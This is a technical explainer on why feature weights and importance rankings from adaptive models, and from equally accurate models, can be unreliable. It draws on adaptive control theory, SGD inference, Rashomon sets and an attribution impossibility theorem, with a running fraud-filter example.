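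These results probably overstate how well PatternLocal would do on real problems, because the researchers tuned each method's settings against known answers, which a bank or a hospital doesn't have. PatternLocal also assumes that a feature means the same thing in every example, which is true of brain scans taken from a standard angle but not of ordinary photographs, and it needs representative training data near each input. For an adaptive model, someone has to choose which period those data come from. Using last month's payments instead of last year's can change the explanation even when the network and its output are the same.

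## When do changing weights settle on something that can be interpreted?

A linear model's weights are hard enough to interpret when they are final. In an adaptive model, the current weights may reflect the data, or only where learning started and when someone looked. A plot of weights that have gone flat doesn't show which, although people tend to assume it means the model has finished learning. Weights can stop moving at values that the data did not determine, and in a changing stream, a model with flat weights may have fallen far behind the data.

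### Why predictions can converge while weights do not

Suppose the bank buys the distance of each payment from two suppliers, and the two columns turn out to be identical. Let $x$ be their common value, and to keep the algebra short, let the outcome be a number equal to $x$ instead of a fraud label. The model's output is $w_1x+w_2x=(w_1+w_2)x$, so any two weights that add up to 1 predict perfectly. A gradient step changes the weights by

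$$-\eta\,(\hat y-y)\,(x,\;x).$$

Both weights receive the same change at every step, so their sum moves towards 1 while their difference stays the same. A learner that starts at $(0,0)$ ends at $(0.5,0.5)$. A learner that already has the weights $(1,0)$, perhaps because the bank added the second supplier later, makes no errors, so its weights never change. A learner that starts at $(0.9,-0.3)$ ends at $(1.1,-0.1)$, with a negative weight on a feature that equals the outcome. All three final models make the same prediction for every payment.

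The final weights are path dependent, meaning they depend on the starting point and the order of events as well as on the data. The weights $(1,0)$ describe the snapshot correctly, but the difference between the two weights reflects only the order in which the bank bought its data.

Some importance scores have the same problem. If $x$ has variance 1, shuffling either copy raises the mean squared error by 0.5 when the weights are $(0.5,0.5)$. When the weights are $(1,0)$, shuffling the first copy raises the error by 2 and shuffling the second has no effect. By contrast, for both sets of weights, the activation pattern is $(1,1)$ and observational SHAP divides the credit equally, because these two scores depend only on the outputs for inputs that actually occur.

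Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues (2019), in *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning*, give the general reason. Adaptive control is the branch of engineering in which a controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs, usually by a rule much like gradient descent. If the labels contain no noise and $w^*$ are the true weights, the prediction error is

$$\hat y-y=(w-w^*)^\top x.$$

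The prediction error is zero whenever the error in the weights is perpendicular to the input, however large the weight error is. The size of each step is proportional to the prediction error, so learning slows as the predictions improve. Gaudio and colleagues point out that many adaptive controllers perform well without their parameters ever reaching the true values.

A penalty on the squares of the weights slowly removes their dependence on the starting point. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty strength of 0.01, each step multiplies the difference between the two weights by 0.999, so 37% of it remains after 1,000 steps. The weights eventually approach an equal split because of the penalty, not because of anything in the payments. A penalty on the absolute sizes wouldn't produce an equal split, because $(1,0)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$ have the same total.

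Separate learning rates for each feature, as in the ad-click system of McMahan and colleagues, can split the weight between copies in another way. If a newly added copy still has three times the learning rate of the original when the correct sum of their weights rises from 1 to 1.4, the weights move from $(1,0)$ to $(1.1,0.3)$.

### Inputs that keep varying in every direction

Control engineers have studied this problem for decades. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, much of the early interest came from autopilots for aircraft that fly under widely varying conditions. Later work established when such a controller also learns its true parameters. The central condition is persistent excitation, which requires the inputs to keep varying in every direction. Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *Online Algorithms and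 Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches*, state it for inputs $\Phi(\tau)$ in continuous time. There must be a window length $T>0$ and a constant $\kappa>0$ such that

$$\int_t^{t+T}\Phi(\tau)\,\Phi(\tau)^\top d\tau\;\succeq\;\kappa I\qquad\text{for every }t\ge t_0.$$

For a stream of payments, a sum over $T$ consecutive payments replaces the integral. The symbol $\succeq$ means that for every vector $v$ of length 1, the sum of $(v^\top x_s)^2$ over the window is at least $\kappa$. This has to hold in every window, so varied payments last year don't make up for uniform payments now. Two identical features fail the test because the sum is always zero for $v=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$.

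If the condition holds, the standard adaptive rule brings the parameter error to zero from any starting point. This guarantee requires a model of the right form, constant true parameters, and noise-free measurements. Gaudio and colleagues describe the condition as both necessary and sufficient. Annaswamy and colleagues note that without it, the parameter error can stay perpendicular to the inputs indefinitely.

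The features don't have to be copies of each other for this to happen. Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Control*, analyse a system whose next output depends on its current output and on an input. For example, suppose a furnace is $y$ degrees above room temperature, and one period later it is $0.5y+u$ degrees above, where $u$ is the heating. With the heating constant at 1, the temperature settles at 2. A model that predicts $0.8y+0.4u$ also gives 2, so it has no errors to correct. If someone then raises the heating to 2, the furnace goes to 3 in the next period, but the model predicts 2.4. Landau and colleagues show that varying the heating in a sine wave would be enough to identify both parameters. Identifying more parameters requires an input with more frequencies, roughly one for every two parameters.

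Nearly identical features satisfy the condition, but their weights converge very slowly. Take two standardised features with a correlation of 0.99, true weights of $(0.5,0.5)$ and a learner that starts at $(1,0)$. The average squared input is 1.99 along the direction in which both features rise together and 0.01 along the direction in which they differ. At a learning rate of 0.1, an error in the sum of the weights halves in about three payments, on average, while an error in their difference takes about 690. After 690 payments, the weights are still around $(0.75,0.25)$. Even the starting weights add only 0.005 to the mean squared error, so an engineer who monitors accuracy would have no reason to suspect that the weights were wrong.

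Variation in the inputs also can't correct a feature's weight when it includes the effect of something the model leaves out. Landau and colleagues show that noise biases the estimates if it is correlated with the inputs. Suppose thieves prefer online shops, but the filter has no feature for online purchases. The weight of any feature that correlates with online shopping may still converge, but to a value that mixes the feature's own effect with part of the effect of online shopping.

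A bank can check for persistent excitation without knowing which payments were fraudulent, because the check needs only the smallest eigenvalue of the sum above, computed over the payments that the filter trained on. The result depends on the window. A feature that is nonzero only in December passes with a one-year window and fails with a one-month window, and in October its weight still dates from the previous December.

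The filter can also reduce the variation. If a bank blocks every distant payment, it may get few labels for such payments, so the filter stops learning about them. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace this dilemma to the control theorist Feldbaum, who argued in 1960 that a controller must both probe an uncertain system and act cautiously on it. Probing reveals more about the system, but too much of it leads to poor control. For a bank, probing would mean letting through some payments that it would otherwise block.

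### Weights that converge to the wrong values

Weights can stop moving even when the inputs don't vary enough. Zhang, Wahlberg and Zhang (2026), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control for Systems with Nonlinear Parameterization*, prove this for systems of the form

$$x_{t+1}=f(A^*x_t+B^*u_t)+\text{noise},$$

where the function $f$ is known and the matrices $A^*$ and $B^*$ are not. Simple recurrent neural networks, which feed their own state back in at each step, have this form. The learner uses a weighted version of least squares that keeps a running record of the directions in which the inputs have varied. Its estimates converge with probability 1, without any excitation condition, to a fixed point that Zhang and colleagues describe as "probably not" the true one. The limit is itself random, so two runs on the same system may settle on different values.

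Their bound on the error indicates what is missing. The squared error shrinks at least as fast as

$$\frac{(\log r_t)^{1+\delta}}{\lambda_t},$$

where $r_t$ is 1 plus the sum of the squared sizes of all inputs so far, $\delta$ is a small positive constant, and $\lambda_t$ measures how much the inputs have varied in the direction where they have varied least. The estimates reach the true values if $\lambda_t$ grows faster than the numerator. This is a weaker requirement than persistent excitation, under which the variation in every direction grows in proportion to time. If $\lambda_t$ stays bounded, as it does with identical features, the bound guarantees nothing.

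The remedy is to add small random disturbances to the control input. These may fade in proportion to $t^{-b}$, but only slowly. If the noise has bounded fourth moments, the theorem requires $b$ to be below about 0.042, so after a million steps the disturbances must still be more than half their original size. The estimates then converge to the true parameters. The controller keeps the system stable even without the disturbances, so stability is no evidence that the estimates are correct.

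A learning rate that shrinks too fast also makes weights stop early. For example, a learner might estimate a true weight of 0.6 on a single feature that is always +1 or −1, starting at zero and using learning rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. On average, each step removes a fraction of the remaining error equal to its learning rate. The product $(1-\tfrac14)(1-\tfrac19)(1-\tfrac1{16})\cdots$ equals one half, so half the error remains and the average weight approaches only 0.3. This happens even though the inputs are as informative as they could be, because the later learning rates are too small to remove the remaining error. To avoid this, the learning rates must add up to infinity.

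### When averaged weights support statistical inference

Under more favourable conditions, weights from online learning come with proper confidence intervals. The method uses the average of all the weight vectors so far, $\bar w_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i$, instead of the latest one. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Inference for Model Parameters in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, build on a theorem by Ruppert (1988) and by Polyak and Juditsky (1992). Let $w^*$ be the weights that minimise the expected loss $F$. Then, as the number of examples grows,

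$$\sqrt n\,(\bar w_n-w^*)\;\Rightarrow\;\mathcal N\big(0,\;A^{-1}SA^{-1}\big).$$

The arrow means that the distribution of the left side approaches the normal distribution on the right. The matrix $A=\nabla^2F(w^*)$ measures how sharply the expected loss curves around its minimum, and $S$ is the covariance of the individual examples' gradients at that minimum. The weights are less certain when the loss is flat in some directions or the gradients are noisy.

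The theorem requires independent examples from an unchanging distribution, a fixed number of weights, and gradient noise with bounded fourth moments. The learning rate must shrink as $\eta\, i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ strictly between 1/2 and 1. The expected loss must also be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least some minimum amount in every direction. For squared error, $A$ is the average of $xx^\top$, so strong convexity again requires the inputs to vary in every direction.

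With squared error, two standardised features and label noise of variance 1, the covariance is $\Sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the features' covariance matrix. After 10,000 examples, each weight has a standard error of 0.010 if the features are uncorrelated and 0.071 if their correlation is 0.99. In the correlated case, the standard error is still only 0.010 for the sum of the weights, but 0.14 for their difference. The data therefore determine the joint effect of the two features much more precisely than how that effect divides between them.

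Weights also take longer to estimate precisely when the outcome is rare. The fraud filter uses logistic regression, for which $A$ and $S$ both equal the average of $p(1-p)\,xx^\top$ when the model is correct. If every payment has a fraud probability close to 0.001, each one carries about a thousandth of the information it would in the squared-error example. Reaching a standard error of 0.010 then takes about 10 million payments instead of 10,000.

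To turn the theorem into an interval, an analyst has to estimate $A^{-1}SA^{-1}$. One way is to estimate $A$ and $S$ separately, but this requires second derivatives of the loss, which existing software may not compute. Zhu, Chen and Wu (2020), in *Online Covariance Matrix Estimation in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use only the sequence of weights. Consecutive weight vectors are almost identical, so their ordinary sample variance would be misleading. The method therefore divides the sequence into blocks $B$ that get longer over time, long enough for different blocks to be nearly independent. In its simpler version the estimate is

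$$\hat\Sigma_n=\frac1n\sum_B\Big(\sum_{k\in B}w_k-l_B\bar w_n\Big)\Big(\sum_{k\in B}w_k-l_B\bar w_n\Big)^\top,$$

where $l_B$ is the number of weight vectors in block $B$. The computer keeps a few running totals and updates them after each example, so it doesn't need to store old weights or know in advance how many examples will come. The 95% interval for weight $j$ is

$$\bar w_{n,j}\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat\Sigma_{n,jj}/n}.$$

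Ranking two features by weight requires an interval for the difference between their weights, which Zhu and colleagues' general formula also covers. For weights 1 and 2, the variance under the square root becomes $\hat\Sigma_{11}+\hat\Sigma_{22}-2\hat\Sigma_{12}$. Suppose the averaged weights are 0.5 and 0.6 after the 10,000 examples above. If the features are uncorrelated, the interval for the difference runs from about 0.07 to 0.13, which excludes zero and so establishes the order. With a correlation of 0.99, it runs from about −0.18 to 0.38, which includes zero and so leaves the order uncertain.

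These intervals need a lot of data to be reliable. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, $\alpha$ was 0.505 and the error in the estimated covariance fell roughly as $n^{-1/8}$, so halving the error takes about 256 times as many examples. With the simplest setting of their block rule, the blocks begin at examples 1, 16, 84, 270 and so on, so 10,000 examples give only nine blocks.

The theorem assumes a fixed number of weights, so models with many features need a different analysis. Agrawalla, Balasubramanian and Ghosal (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Linear Functionals of Online Least-Squares SGD When t≳d^{1+δ}*, prove a normal approximation for the latest weights of a linear model when the number of examples grows slightly faster than the number of features. They also estimate the variance online, so an analyst can test whether a feature's weight is zero. If the relation between features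 and outcome isn't linear, the test concerns the best linear approximation to it.

Several of these conditions fail in most deployed systems:

- The data are rarely independent draws from one distribution. Card payments, for example, change with the calendar, as Lucas and colleagues found. Under concept drift, $w^*$ itself moves, so there is no single value for an interval to cover.
- Strong convexity fails for identical features, and also for neural networks, which typically have many equally good sets of weights. Penalties that hold weights at exactly zero cause a separate problem, because the averaged weights are then no longer approximately normal, as Chen and colleagues point out.
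- Learning rates often follow other schedules. The rate $1/\sqrt t$ from the fraud example lies just outside the permitted range, and a system that has to follow drift may use a constant rate.
- The model can affect its own training data, as when a bank never finds out whether a payment that it blocked was fraudulent.

Even when all the conditions hold, the interval is for $w^*$, the best weights for this kind of model on these data. An analyst who reports averaged weights while the bank uses the latest ones is not describing the model that makes the decisions.

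### Noise and lag when learning never stops

If the best weights keep moving, a learner whose step size shrinks to zero will eventually stop following them. A constant step size avoids this but leaves permanent noise in the learner's weights. A model with one feature is enough to work out this trade-off.

Let the feature $x_t$ be +1 or −1, and let the outcome be $y_t=w^*_tx_t+\varepsilon_t$, where the label noise $\varepsilon_t$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The best weight takes a random walk, $w^*_{t+1}=w^*_t+u_t$, in which each step $u_t$ has mean zero and variance $q$. All the noise terms are independent. With a constant step size $m$, the learner updates its weight by

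$$w_{t+1}=w_t+m\,x_t\,(y_t-w_tx_t)=w_t+m\,(w^*_t-w_t)+m\,x_t\varepsilon_t,$$

because $x_t^2=1$. The error $e_t=w_t-w^*_t$ therefore follows

$$e_{t+1}=(1-m)\,e_t+m\,x_t\varepsilon_t-u_t.$$

The three terms on the right are independent of each other, so their variances add. After enough steps, the variance of the error reaches a constant value $V$ that satisfies $V=(1-m)^2V+m^2\sigma^2+q$. Solving for $V$ gives

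$$V=\frac{m^2\sigma^2+q}{2m-m^2}.$$

The part with $\sigma^2$ is noise from individual labels, which grows with the step size. The part with $q$ is lag, which grows as the step size shrinks. For $\sigma^2=1$ and $q=0.0001$, the formula gives these values:

| Step size $m$ | Variance from noise | Variance from lag | Standard error of the weight | Mean squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
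| 0.1 | 0.0526 | 0.0005 | 0.23 | 1.053 |
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.10 | 1.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0500 | 0.22 | 1.051 |

The best step size is close to $\sqrt q/\sigma$, which is 0.01 here. No other constant step size brings the standard error below 0.10. If the noise and the drift are normally distributed, no method that relies on past labels can do better, because the Kalman filter, which is optimal for this problem, converges to the same rule with this step size.

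The largest and smallest steps in the table leave the weight almost equally far from its best value, but their plots would look very different. The weight typically moves by about 0.1 with each payment at $m=0.1$ and by about 0.001 at $m=0.001$, so the smaller step makes it look settled when it is about as far off. Prediction error doesn't distinguish the two either, since it differs by only 0.002. An analyst could run copies of the model with several step sizes, and the step size of the copy with the lowest prediction error would give a rough idea of how fast the best weight is moving.

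Vlaski, Rizk and Sayed (2020), in *Tracking Performance of Online Stochastic Learners*, derive a similar trade-off for a broad class of learning rules. For a linear model with many features and a small step size, the expected squared error of the whole weight vector is eventually at most about

$$\frac{1}{2\lambda_{\min}}\Big(\frac{\xi^2}{m}+m\,\mathrm{Tr}(R)\,\sigma^2\Big).$$

Here $R$ is the average of $xx^\top$, $\lambda_{\min}$ is its smallest eigenvalue, and $\xi^2$ is the drift variance summed over all the weights. For a single feature of ±1, this reduces to $(q/m+m\sigma^2)/2$, which agrees with the exact formula when $m$ is small. When features are nearly identical, $\lambda_{\min}$ is very small, so the errors in their learned weights can be very large. With the same noise, a step size of 0.01 and two best weights that drift independently, the standard error of the difference between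 the learned weights is about 0.14 if the features are uncorrelated and about 1.0 if their correlation is 0.99.

A random walk is a mild form of drift because its steps partly cancel out. If the best weight instead rises by a fixed amount $c$ with every payment, the learned weight eventually trails it by $c/m$ on average. With $c=0.001$, the gap is 0.01 for $m=0.1$, 0.1 for $m=0.01$, and 1 for $m=0.001$. The squared gap grows with $1/m^2$, rather than with $1/m$ as it does for a random walk, and Vlaski and colleagues find the same difference in their bounds. If thieves switch tactics overnight and the best weight jumps, a learner with $m=0.01$ needs about 230 labelled payments to close 90% of the gap, plus the days or weeks the labels take to arrive.

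### Ordering two weights from one snapshot

Suppose a fraud analyst finds weights of 0.5 on amount and 0.6 on distance in today's snapshot. Assume both features take the values ±1 and are uncorrelated, with noise and drift as in the table. The errors in the two weights are then uncorrelated too, so the standard error of their difference is about $\sqrt2$ times that of one weight. At the best step size, the standard error of the difference is 0.14, larger than the observed difference of 0.1. A rough 95% interval for the true difference runs from −0.18 to 0.38.

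If the best weights were 0.5 and 0.6, a snapshot would show them in the wrong order about 24% of the time at $m=0.01$, assuming normally distributed errors. At $m=0.1$ or $m=0.001$, the order would be wrong about 38% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. To be reasonably confident of the order, the analyst would need a gap between the weights of about 0.28 at the best step size and about 0.65 at $m=0.1$.

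Checking again the next day may add little, because the errors persist. At $m=0.01$, the errors in snapshots ten payments apart have a correlation of 0.90, which falls to 0.37 for snapshots 100 payments apart. Ten consecutive snapshots that all rank distance first are therefore little more evidence than one. At $m=0.001$, the correlation is still 0.90 after 100 payments, so a ranking can stay the same for a long time and still be wrong. Averaging over many snapshots reduces the noise but adds lag, as smoothing does for importance scores.

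The doubt is only about the best weights at the time, since the snapshot itself does give distance the larger weight.

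## Can equally accurate models rank the features differently?

Two models can predict equally well and still rank the same features in opposite orders. In an extreme case, an online learner has two identical features and can divide the weight between them in any proportion. Reversals can also happen when the features differ, even if exactly one set of weights is best.

### Two filters with the same error

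Suppose the fraud filter receives two distances for each payment: from the shop to the cardholder's home ($x_1$), and from the shop to the place of the previous payment ($x_2$). Both are standardised, and their correlation $\rho$ is 0.9. To keep the algebra short, let the outcome again be a number instead of a fraud label,

$$y=0.5x_1+0.5x_2+\varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1. The best weights are $(0.5,0.5)$, with a mean squared error of 1. Shifting an amount $\delta$ of weight from one distance to the other changes each prediction by $\delta(x_1-x_2)$, which raises the error by

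$$\delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1-x_2)=2\delta^2(1-\rho).$$

For $\delta=0.2$ the increase is only 0.008. Filter A, with weights $(0.7,0.3)$, and filter B, with weights $(0.3,0.7)$, therefore both have an error of 1.008. Even with unlimited test payments, the bank would have no reason to prefer either filter.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, derive the permutation importance of a linear model from its weights and the covariances in the data. For the first of two features it is

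$$2w_1\big(\mathrm{Cov}(y,x_1)-w_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,x_2)\big).$$

| Filter | Error | Importance of $x_1$ | Importance of $x_2$ | Both shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best, $(0.5,0.5)$ | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.900 |
| A, $(0.7,0.3)$ | 1.008 | 0.952 | 0.192 | 1.900 |
| B, $(0.3,0.7)$ | 1.008 | 0.192 | 0.952 | 1.900 |

Each row describes its own filter correctly. A fault in the first distance would harm filter A about five times as much as a fault in the second, and the reverse is true for filter B. The last column gives the importance of the two distances when an analyst shuffles them together, keeping each pair intact. This joint importance is the same for all three filters, which differ only in how much they rely on each distance.

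When two features are strongly correlated, a model can reverse their ranking with little extra error. If the true weights were $(0.6,0.4)$, a filter with these weights swapped would have an extra error of 0.08 if the distances were uncorrelated, but only 0.008 if their correlation were 0.9.

### The range of reliance among good models

Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. Fisher and colleagues turned it into a measurement. They start with a class of models $\mathcal F$, such as all linear models, and a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ that sets the standard of accuracy. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ above that of the reference:

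$$\mathcal R(\epsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\;\mathbb E[L(f)]\le\mathbb E[L(f_{\text{ref}})]+\epsilon\}.$$

They measure model reliance as the loss after scrambling a feature divided by the loss before, so a value of 1 means no reliance. For filter A, it is 1.94 for the first distance and 1.19 for the second. Their main results remain similar when they use the difference between the two losses instead, which is permutation importance.

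They then look for the lowest and highest reliance on a feature in the set, and call this range model class reliance. With the best filter as the reference and a margin of 0.01, the permutation importance of either distance ranges from 0.17 to 1.01. If the distances were uncorrelated, it would range only from 0.40 to 0.60. A low upper end means a developer can drop the feature with little loss of accuracy, whatever model they choose from the class. A high lower end means every good model in the class relies heavily on it. If two features' ranges don't overlap, their order is the same throughout the set. Overlapping ranges don't prove that the order reverses, because reliance on both features could rise and fall together from one model to the next.

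Fisher and colleagues find the two ends of the range by repeatedly minimising weighted combinations of the original loss and the scrambled loss. This is practical for linear models and for kernel regression, which predicts from a case's similarity to stored examples, but they describe it as an open problem for neural networks. They also prove bounds on how far a range calculated from a sample can be from the true one, but they estimate the uncertainty by resampling the data because the bounds are too wide to use as confidence intervals.

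Researchers can use the range of a feature's importance across good models to learn about a model they cannot inspect. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending, by fitting their own models to its published scores. They concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. To reach this conclusion, they assumed that at least one good model in their class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

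Some of the range comes from information that the features share. Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which scrambles a feature only among cases with the same values for the other features. For filter A, the increases in error are then 0.133 and 0.057. The gap between them is much smaller, but filter B still has the opposite ranking.

### Resampling the data as well

The Rashomon set depends on the sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 resamples from a dataset of 124 cases, and the number of good decision trees ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. In one resample, the good trees' reliance on a particular feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some of them did not need it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which would make the feature look essential.

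Their method combines both sources of uncertainty. It draws a new dataset $D_b$ by sampling cases with replacement, finds every good model for it, and calculates the share of those models in which feature $j$ has an importance $\phi_j$ of at most $k$. Averaging these shares over all resamples gives the Rashomon Importance Distribution:

$$\mathrm{RID}_j(k)=\mathbb E_{D_b}\!\left[\frac{\big|\{f\in\mathcal R(D_b):\phi_j(f,D_b)\le k\}\big|}{|\mathcal R(D_b)|}\right].$$

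Each resample counts equally, however many good models it has. To estimate the value at a given $k$ to within $t$ with probability $1-\delta$, an analyst needs at least $\frac{1}{2t^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$ resamples. Estimating it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence therefore requires at least 738 resamples.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems where they knew which features produced the outcome. It separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones perfectly, but so did four simpler methods. In a harder test, they calculated intervals from one dataset and checked whether these contained each feature's importance under the true data-generating process on 500 new datasets. The method's intervals did so 95% of the time, while each of the other methods in the comparison failed almost completely on at least one feature. Its intervals were also more reproducible.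 On noisy problems, intervals from independent datasets had a median overlap of 0.69 (1 is a perfect match), compared with less than 0.55 for two methods that didn't resample the data.

They also applied it to 14,614 HIV-infected cells, half with a high viral load, using 100 genetic measurements to predict whether a cell's load was high. A little-studied gene, LINC00486, ranked highest, with a 78.4% probability of positive importance. With model class reliance alone, the range for this gene included zero in 96.2% of the resamples.

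The results depend on finding every good model, which in 2023 was possible for only a few kinds of model, including sparse decision trees and linear models. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026) also list methods that find or approximate this set of good models, called the Rashomon set, for risk scores, additive models and one type of neural network. They point out that a Rashomon set built from the recorded features can mislead if an important feature is missing. In data on loan defaults, the share of an applicant's accounts with a balance looked important on its own, but the interval for its importance included zero after they added other features. They address this problem by widening the set by an amount that reflects how much the missing features might matter, which the analyst has to judge.

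### The Attribution Impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn the conflict between models like A and B into a theorem. Let $\phi_j(f)$ be the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$. They consider three properties that someone might want from a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model $f$ if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $\phi_j(f)>\phi_k(f)$.
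- It is stable if it is one fixed ranking that applies to every model.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

Models have the Rashomon property if, for any two features in a correlated group, some model $f$ gives the first more importance and another model $f'$ gives the second more. The theorem is that when the models have this property, no ranking can be stable, complete and faithful to all of them.

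Suppose, for contradiction, that a ranking is faithful, stable and complete, and that features $j$ and $k$ are in the same group. Because the ranking is complete, it has to put one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. Because it is stable, it has to keep that order for every model, including $f'$. But $f'$ gives $k$ more importance than $j$, so a faithful ranking has to put $k$ above $j$. If the ranking puts $k$ above $j$ instead, model $f$ leads to the same contradiction.

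Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, so its validity isn't in question, but how much it adds is less clear. A ranking is ordinarily called stable if it changes little when the training changes a little. Here it must not change at all, while faithfulness requires it to follow each model. In an appendix, they concede that saying a fixed ranking can't agree with conflicting models just restates the premise. The premise also sets no requirement for accuracy, so a good model and a useless one would satisfy it.

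Disagreement between models matters in practice if a bank might deploy those models. Caraker and colleagues argue from symmetry that such models will disagree. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then any model that relies more on one of them has a mirror image that relies more on the other and has the same error. Filters A and B are mirror images. Caraker and colleagues list zero correlation as a way to avoid the theorem's conclusion, but the symmetry argument doesn't need correlation. With uncorrelated distances, the weights $(0.57,0.43)$ and $(0.43,0.57)$ also have equal errors and opposite rankings.

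Real features are rarely exact mirror images, so for most pairs the disagreement is a matter of degree. Suppose the difference between two features' importances varies from one training run to the next with mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the variation is roughly normal, a single run reverses the average order with probability

$$\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This comes to 50% for features of equal average importance, 16% when the difference equals one standard deviation, and 2% when it equals two. Caraker and colleagues compared the formula with 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. It was accurate when $\Delta/\sigma$ was at least 0.5, but below that it predicted reversals in 40% of runs and they observed 18%.

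### How lopsided boosted trees become

The theorem doesn't indicate how large the differences in importance will be. Caraker and colleagues derive a figure for gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. Once the first tree uses one of two correlated features, it has already captured much of what the other could contribute, leaving only a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the second feature's variance. Over $T$ trees they put the number of splits at

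$$\frac{T}{2-\rho^2}\quad\text{for the first feature and}\quad\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,T}{2-\rho^2}\quad\text{for the other}.$$

If importance is proportional to the number of splits, the first feature is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as important as the second. With a correlation of 0.9 and 100 trees, the first feature gets about 84 splits and the second about 16, a ratio of 5.26. The random seed alone may determine which feature comes first.

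Their own measurements are mostly far below the formula when the correlation is high. They trained models with XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, on artificial data with groups of five correlated features:

| Depth of trees | $\rho=0.5$ | $\rho=0.9$ | $\rho=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.33 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
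| 10 | 2.25 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

One reason is that a tree with a single split captures only part of a feature's signal, about 64% of the variance if the feature follows a normal distribution. Caraker and colleagues correct for this with the ratio $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. With a fitted $\alpha$ of 0.60, the formula gives 1.95 at a correlation of 0.9, close to the 1.99 measured for trees of depth 1. They found no good fit for depth 10, where the measured ratio is above 2 even at a correlation of 0.3.

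The other assumptions are also rough. The derivation requires the importance per split to be constant across features and models, but in a breast cancer dataset it typically varied by 35% of its average for trees of depth 1 and by 66% for trees of depth 6. The derivation also assumes that all features in a group are equally correlated and that different groups are independent. Caraker and colleagues describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction. The measurements support the idea that boosting favours one feature of a correlated group, but at high correlations the formula's estimate of how much could be wrong by a factor of two to eight.

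### How often rankings reverse

To find out how common reversals are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They ranked features by average absolute SHAP value and checked every pair with a correlation above 0.5. A pair counted as unstable if at least three of the 20 models (more than 10%) disagreed with the majority about the order. They found at least one unstable pair in 52 datasets, or 68%.

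The paper's introduction describes this as a change in the most important feature, but the survey counted a reversal anywhere in the ranking. A swap between two features near the bottom would count, even if it made no practical difference. The chance of finding at least one unstable pair also grows with the number of pairs. The survey found one in 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features and in 93% of the rest.

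Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because a sample of 20 models often misses a pair that is just over the threshold. But chance can also cause a pair below the threshold to be counted as unstable. If only 5% of all possible models disagree about a pair, a sample of 20 will include at least three of them 7.5% of the time. In a dataset with 20 such pairs, the probability of counting at least one as unstable would be about 79% if the pairs were independent. The survey is therefore good evidence that reversals are common among correlated features, but the exact percentage is not very informative.

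Correlation between two features isn't enough to make their order reverse. In the breast cancer data, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order reversed in 48% of comparisons. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, an applicant's age and the length of their credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age was three times as important and the order never reversed.

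Fraud filters may be especially prone to reversals because fraud is rare. In artificial data with a correlation of 0.8, Caraker and colleagues found that 7 of 20 pairs were unstable when the two outcomes were equally common. With five negative cases for every positive one, all 20 were unstable. They suggest that a rare outcome constrains the model less, so more models fit about equally well.

### Averaging over models and reporting ties

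Since the three properties conflict, Caraker and colleagues give up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains $M$ models independently, averages each feature's importance over them, and reports a tie where the average doesn't establish an order. On artificial data, single models reversed the order of correlated features 16% to 19% of the time. Resampling the data used to compute SHAP values for a single model didn't change this rate, because the disagreement is between models. Averaging over 25 models reduced it to between 3% and 4%.

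To decide which pairs are tied, they calculate the difference in importance within each model and compare its average $\bar D$ with its standard error:

$$Z=\frac{|\bar D|}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt M}.$$

Here $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences. If $Z$ is below 1.96, they report a tie. They suggest a first check with five models, but 1.96 is too lenient for so few. If the differences are normally distributed, the usual 5% threshold is then 2.78.

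The number of models needed follows from the same reasoning. An average over $M$ models has the wrong order with probability $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma)$. Keeping this below 5% requires $\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma$ to be at least 1.645, and therefore

$$M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

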